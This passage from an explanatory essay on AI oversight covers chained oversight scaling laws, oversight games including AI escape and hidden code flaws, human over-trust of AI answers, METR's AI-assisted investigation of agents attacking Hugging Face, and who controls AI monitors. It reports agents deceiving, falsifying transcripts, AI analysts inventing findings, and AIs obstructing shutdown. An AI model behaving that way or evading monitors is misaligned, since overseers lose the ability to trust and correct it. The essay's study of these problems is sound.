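If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the large model would score 90 per cent when trained on correct answers, then a score of 75 per cent when trained on the teacher's answers recovers half of the gap. In the main result, a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 supervised the far more capable GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 reached almost the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also reinforced its own confident answers, even where they differed from the teacher's.

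The method did much worse at training reward models, the task that matters most for training on human approval. A strong student can also learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. If the city's reviewers always overlook clauses that take effect after five years, a capable student might learn that such clauses don't matter. Human mistakes may also be easier to imitate than a small model's. If so, these experiments overstate how promising the method is.

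A later approach uses no weak teacher. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own answers, choosing the set of answers that fitted together best. On three standard tasks, this worked as well as training on correct answers and better than training on answers from paid human raters. However, the method can draw out only ideas the model already has. It also removes people's judgements from training, so it may make a model more accurate without giving people more control over it.

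### The chance that a whole chain holds

The experiments on debate and weak teachers each test a single pair of overseer and overseen. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a whole chain of such pairs would succeed. They noted that other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards. For example, the standard for US nuclear reactors is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

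They treat each link as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an overseen AI, called Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Each player has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players use. If the overseer's score is $E_G$ and the overseen AI's score is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Players with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player a 91 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 800 gives a 99 per cent chance.

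A model that is good at most things may still be a poor overseer, so Engels and colleagues separate general ability from skill at each game. They measure general ability with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They also give each model two scores per game, one as overseer and one as overseen.

The researchers expect skill at a game to depend on general ability in three phases. Below some level of ability, a model can't play at all. Then skill rises steadily with ability, until the best players can't improve any further, as in noughts and crosses. A slope of 2 in the middle phase means that 100 more points of general ability add 200 points of skill at the game. The researchers found roughly this pattern when language models wrote programs to play a simple counting game.

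In a chain with $n$ steps, the first overseer faces a slightly stronger AI. If the overseer wins, that AI becomes the trusted overseer of the next one. The steps divide the total gap in general ability equally. Every overseer has to win, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product

$$p_{\text{chain}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

A chain therefore differs from a group of monitors that all watch the same agent, where one alert monitor can make up for the others' mistakes.

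Let $G$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final AI, and let $D$ be the final AI's lead over the first overseer in the game itself. If both slopes are 1, the product becomes

$$p_{\text{chain}} = \left(1+10^{(D-G+G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Here $D-G$ is the lead an overseen AI would have over an overseer of equal general ability. The term $G/n$ is the extra lead the AI gets from being one step more able. More steps make each game easier for the overseer but add games it could lose.

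With a general gap of 400, the results depend on who has the advantage in the game:

| Steps | Final AI leads by 400 in the game | First overseer leads by 400 in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 93.2% |

If an overseer and an overseen AI of equal general ability are evenly matched, even a tiny step gives the overseer slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of winning, so adding steps only adds chances to fail. When the final AI leads by 400 points and there are two steps, the overseer wins each one 24 per cent of the time, and both about 6 per cent of the time.

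When the first overseer leads by 400, it would beat an overseen AI of its own general ability 99 per cent of the time. Splitting the gap into two smaller steps raises the chance of winning each game from 91 to 97 per cent, which more than offsets the added risk of having to win twice. By the fourth step, adding steps hardly makes each game easier, and the extra chances to lose outweigh the benefit.

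Chains can help much more when the general gap is large. Suppose the final AI still leads by 400 in the game, but the general gap is 1,500. A single step still succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while five steps succeed 95 per cent. The AIs in between are much worse at defeating oversight than the final one, so the first overseer can start with an easy opponent, and each trusted AI can then oversee the next.

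The best number of steps has no simple formula in general. Engels and colleagues proved that in games that very strongly favour the overseer, it approaches

$$n^* = \frac{G\ln 10}{400},$$

which is about 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500. When the overseen AI has the advantage at equal general ability, their calculations suggest that a single step is best. Recursive oversight therefore depends on finding tasks in which the overseer has an advantage over an equally able opponent.

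### Four oversight games

To find out who has the advantage in practice, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chain succeeds at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue for three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the hidden opponent | 13.5% |
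| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These rates already assume the best number of steps for each game. At this gap, Debate's rate is much higher than the others but hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The researchers estimate that success becomes even less likely as the final AI gets stronger.

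The trends are more encouraging than the rates. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better at defeating oversight. In Mafia, both skills improved, but the overseers' improved faster. In Backdoor Code, however, overseers barely improved while their opponents improved a lot. The stronger opponents gained mostly by producing more flaws that worked, and their working flaws were no harder to detect. The trends also varied with the questions. On BoolQ, one of the four question sets used in Debate, better judges had almost no advantage.

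The rates are rough estimates. The models' general scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so the results for a gap of 400 assume that the trends continue beyond the observed range. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may show different trends.

The games leave out many of the difficulties of real oversight. The researchers told the models to work against the overseer, and a model that had learned to do so in training might act differently. In Wargames, an AI only had to describe plans that would work in a story, and another AI decided whether they had worked. The flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, but a real flaw might involve several files. The two debaters always opposed each other, although capable AIs might cooperate to mislead the judge.

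The researchers also measured only single steps and assumed that the results of different steps are independent. A larger assumption is that an AI becomes trustworthy once an overseer has beaten it. If the city's monitor catches the purchasing agent in one fraud, that fraud is stopped, but the city still has no reason to let the agent oversee a stronger AI. Someone would first have to correct whatever led to the fraud and show that the correction had worked.

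Even a fairly reliable chain could fail before long if people had to rebuild it for every new generation of AI. If each generation has a probability $f$ of escaping oversight permanently, the number of generations until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

$$\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

In the example with a gap of 400 Elo points, the best chain fails 6 per cent of the time, so control would have an even chance of lasting about 11 generations. If a new generation arrived every six months, that would be roughly five and a half years. To cut the failure rate of a single step to one in 10,000, the overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 points.

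### The person at the start of the chain

The first overseer in the chain is supposed to be a person, but that person's judgement may depend on what the AI has already said. Someone who knows that an AI is usually right may start out believing its answer and then look for reasons to agree. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

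*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple forms of help for people in this position. In the first study, 192 participants answered hard questions that required specialist knowledge and had two possible answers. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on these questions 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, chatted freely with the AI, and then gave new estimates. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. The researchers also varied whether participants could earn extra money for good responses.

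Reading both sides made participants more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. This can easily happen when the AI is usually right. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the AI's wrong answers but also rejects 10 per cent of its right ones. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, the reviewer corrects 7.5 answers in every 100 and wrongly rejects another 7.5, which is no better than accepting every answer.

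If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the same reviewer corrects 1.5 answers and spoils 9.5. As an AI gets more accurate, a reviewer has to become much better at recognising its correct answers, or the review will spoil more answers than it corrects. A city may still want the review if missing a mistake does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer, as it would with a demolition order.

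In the second study, participants read long answers from the same AI and could search online to check them. One group also received research guidance from the AI. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage, so letting an AI explain how to check its own work may add little.

Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2022. In their experiment, people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

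A simpler explanation is that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This improves the team's results as long as people know things the model doesn't, so the improvement should shrink as models learn more. Such an improvement doesn't show that people can tell when the model is wrong about a subject they don't understand.

### METR's AI analysts

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used a chain of oversight. The three investigators directed AI analysts, many of which managed large groups of other AI agents. Together the agents turned about 1,300 transcripts into well over a thousand pages of analysis, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

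The investigators tried to check samples of the analysis by hand, but the agents' messages and reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of context. The analysts' reports were often hard to follow too, and did not always highlight the most important findings. METR says its investigators had to defer to the analysts "to a substantial extent in practice".

The analysts made some basic mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed. The investigators worried that this might have made the report's account of the agents' reasoning and deception too favorable, or made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

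Changing the instructions improved the analysts' work somewhat. METR still believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. But people could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI, so the investigators had to choose between relying on imperfect analysts and learning much less.

Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts used as evidence, although the cases METR found were all minor and easy to spot.

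For some questions, the investigators could check the analysis against outside evidence. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the investigators reconstructed them. OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, which let them test the method. To check whether many transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

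The 20 known times served much the same purpose as the money that Ann took from the till. Nobody had similar correct answers about what the agents had intended, the question on which an analyst's sympathy for them could do the most damage. Future investigators could mix in transcripts whose authors' aims they already know and check how often the analysts describe those aims correctly. Hall and Thompson have begun to study the related question of whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

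## Who controls the monitors

METR's investigators could study the July attack only because OpenAI gave them access. However many AIs check one another, people still decide what counts as a violation, who reviews the hard cases, who may read the logs, who can order a shutdown and who can change the monitor. A city official who held all five powers could tell the monitor to ignore purchases from a friend's firm, appoint a reviewer who never asks questions and keep the logs from the council, even if the monitor still caught 90 per cent of everyone else's fraud.

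### Five final powers

OpenAI describes its arrangements mainly in two documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, covers the company's own rules for severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets Californian and European law. Together with the terms for outside assessors, they divide the powers roughly like this:

| Power | Who holds it at OpenAI | Who can check |
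|---|---|---|
| Setting what counts as a violation | Senior staff propose changes to the framework, and the legal department runs the process | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees material changes |
| Appointing reviewers | OpenAI chooses its outside assessors | Assessors can take some disputes to the committee |
| Seeing the logs | OpenAI's security and training teams | Assessors see what OpenAI has agreed to show them |
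| Ordering a shutdown | Response teams contain incidents, and leadership decides on safeguards | The committee oversees leadership's decisions |
| Changing the monitor | Leadership, if the change counts as a safeguard | The committee |

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee that receives material changes to the governance framework "for oversight". The framework doesn't say that the committee has to approve them. OpenAI publishes each material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

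OpenAI defines the tiers of loss-of-control risk in its framework and decides whether a model has reached one, so the company that wants to release a model also judges whether its own monitors still work on it. In the second tier, a model can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. In the third, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory and bases its decision on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

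New laws increasingly treat AI companies' safety frameworks as a form of outside accountability, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. A regulator who checks whether a company followed its framework is partly holding the company to rules it wrote itself.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and top management can accept or reject its recommendations. The governance framework does not name anyone who can stop a training run. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), state attorneys general secured commitments that leave OpenAI's nonprofit in control of such safety decisions, including how soon to resume training after an incident. The campaign group sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising too little oversight.

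The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and a designated officer the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As in OpenAI's documents, executives made the decisions, with a board above them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

### The Democracy Levels Framework

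None of those people answers to the public in the way a city council does. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Their "unilateral authority" is whoever could otherwise decide alone, such as a company's management. In the city, the levels might look like this:

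| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The purchasing officer writes the agent's rules alone |
| L1 | Informs | Residents advise, and the officer uses what seems helpful |
| L2 | Specifies | Residents write the rules, which apply unless the officer vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The officer can't veto the rules, provided they are lawful and feasible |
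| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding vote takes place whenever the city buys a new agent |
| L5 | Governs itself | Residents' institutions also decide when votes take place and how they work |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. The city's panel of nine would be at L4 for large contracts if residents chose its members, because every contract above 500,000 dollars automatically goes to a binding vote. The monitor's settings could still be at L0.

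Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution at about L1. The public's principles informed a research model, and Anthropic later used one of those principles to train a model it released. The process could have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the principles, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but only L1 when it advises on policy.

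The Oversight Board also shows why a high level isn't enough. Its rulings bind Meta, but it was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately. They ask, for instance, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the organisation can legally bind itself to the result. A binding vote by badly informed people could commit a company to a dangerous rule.

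By these definitions, OpenAI's control over its monitors is at L0, since no democratic process is formally part of it. OpenAI's exercise in ranking answers, which the company used as advice, was at L1, but it concerned what models should say, not who monitors them. Outside evaluators can make a company's decisions better informed and more visible, but they don't change the level because the company still makes those decisions.

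### What outside evaluators may see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give employee-like access to embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working within a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on a model's surroundings, such as whether the company's monitors cover all of the model's uses.

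The two promises have turned out differently. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with separate terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give details of three of the arrangements:

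| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look | Six METR employees | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December | Six people, for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
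| What the company may remove | Narrowly defined information, and METR can dispute this in public | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Where findings go | A public report that Anthropic can't veto | A public report, and an unredacted one to the board's committee | Two public reports |

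Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap for this subject, because most of the July attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

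In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, a narrower job than it had proposed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

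Access to staff is a particular problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Suppose five of 200 employees know that somebody switched off a monitor. Assessors who interview ten employees at random have a 23 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five, and those who interview 50 have a 77 per cent chance. If the company chooses whom they interview, the chance could be zero even with 50 interviews.

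OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, though this doesn't supply the missing fact.

Under the terms that Transluce describes, a bad finding does not automatically affect training or release, though it can embarrass the company and alert its board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. In the city, this would be like letting an auditor read the payment log but leaving the purchasing officer to decide whether to stop a suspicious payment.

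### What governments add

Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its new assessments towards the accord. The access and redactions in those assessments therefore depend on what OpenAI negotiated with each assessor.

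State law could make outside review compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California plans a register of auditors. If the state decided who could join the register and companies had to choose from it, companies would have less power to appoint their own reviewers. The audits will be most useful if the state receives the full report, including anything the company removes from the public version.

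California has also turned to the courts, suing OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but a court can order a company to hand over evidence that an embedded assessor could only request.

The European Union has the broadest formal powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds a problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever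 is higher. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so it may see much more than it publishes.

These powers are much stronger than an evaluator's right to publish, but using them well takes expertise and time. A recall also has little effect on a model the company has never released. For the July agents, somebody needed access to the training and test systems while the agents were still running.

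### Police that obey a few people

Better access would help only if the people who receive a warning want to act on it. AI police create a further danger, because whoever commands them could use them against rivals, critics or the public. Human police and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, so one that needs 100 officers may fail, but 100 copies of the same obedient model would all carry it out.

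The earlier experiments, in which AIs obstructed another AI's shutdown, make this problem harder to solve. Developers have good reason to train that disobedience out of police AIs. But the more reliably police AIs obey, the more useful they become to a small group that wants to misuse them.

The group would gain more power if the government depended on it. A government may come to need AI to counter AI-run fraud, hacking and surveillance, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's models were far ahead of all others, the government might have to rely on that company for protection from the company's own AI. An AI secretly loyal to the chief executive would then be dangerous even if it had no aims of its own.

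Competition between several equally capable companies would limit this danger, but a close race leaves each company less time for safety work. Another remedy is to require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no firm keeps a much stronger AI for itself. This would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. A third remedy is to train AI police to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop any executive from secretly changing the training. But the law is often unclear, and police that interpret it for themselves might refuse a legitimate shutdown order.

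Separating the five powers is a more modest protection. In the city, the council could write the rules, an independent auditor could hold a copy of the logs, and any change to the monitor could require two officials from different departments to agree. Any single official could still order a temporary stop, because a mistaken stop usually does less damage than a hidden change to the rules. These measures make abuse harder, but they fail if the same group controls everyone involved. Moving the police from a company to a government doesn't remove the risk either, because, as Ovadya and colleagues point out, politicians may also want to concentrate and entrench their own power.

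### Keeping the vote and losing influence

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of output as pay, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy, so firms have to take account of what ordinary people can do and what they want.

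If AI does most work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. People then earn a smaller share of income, have less to spend, and can put less pressure on employers by striking. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of further automation. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. All of this could happen without any AI plotting against people, and every step could be legal and properly approved, so a monitor that checks for violations would have nothing to flag.

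If the city's panel keeps voting on fifteen acts a week, it will review 0.15 per cent of all purchasing actions with one agent and 0.00075 per cent with 200. The city may also stop training purchasing officers because it expects the agents to take over their work, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The off switch would still work, but using it would cost far more if nobody else could buy anything. If a day's shutdown cost 1 million dollars instead of 100,000, the chance of fraud needed to justify it would rise from 67 to 95 per cent.

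One reply is that people could live on profits instead of wages, by owning shares or receiving a public income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might make people richer, but answer that AI systems would still make a growing share of economic decisions, leaving people with less say over how the economy develops. In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

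Voters could also act while they still have influence. Norway built strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has stayed a democracy even though the state needs relatively little of its citizens' labour to earn oil revenue. This suggests that institutions can survive such income if they are already strong, but Norway's government still depends on human workers for almost everything else it does.

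Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and don't estimate how fast the change would happen. Labour's share of American output stayed fairly steady through more than a century of automation, which is a reason to doubt that it must now collapse. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other work, whereas AI might do nearly all mental work. The disagreement is largely about whether people will still have work that others need. If they don't, moving a company from L1 to L4 would give the public more formal power, but it would not restore the dependence on people that made institutions listen to them.

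### Speed and secrecy

Ovadya and colleagues answer the objection that public control would slow AI down and help less democratic countries. They concede that democratic processes can be very slow but argue that better methods could speed them up. They don't measure how long such processes would take, so their answer is hard to judge in general, though it is easier to judge when the five powers are considered separately.

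When an agent is breaking into a company, the police AI or an official has to act at once, without waiting for a vote. But OpenAI plans to assess its governance framework only once every 12 months, unless something changes sooner, so a three-month public process could fit between two assessments without delaying any alerts. An urgent new rule could take effect immediately and lapse after, say, 60 days unless the public body confirmed it. Choosing auditors could work on a similar timetable.

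Releases are a harder case because a company can lose customers during a month's delay, and a competitor may catch up. If a public body set the safety tests beforehand, it could avoid most of the delay of deciding each release separately, although somebody would still have to judge whether a model had passed. The need for speed is therefore a strong argument against public votes on individual actions, but only a weak one against public control of the rules.

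Secrecy is also a constraint. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows this information to evaluators instead of publishing it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that this can work. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything removed.

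Outsiders thus publicly qualified a company's account without publishing its secrets. But this is one case, the company was willing, and readers still have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. Reuters also found, in the report NDTV carried, that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Secrecy can justify leaving a model's architecture out of a report. It is a much weaker reason to let a company choose which employees an evaluator may interview, because the evaluator can hear a secret without publishing it. OpenAI has agreed that its board's committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. A regulator bound to confidentiality could receive the same copy.
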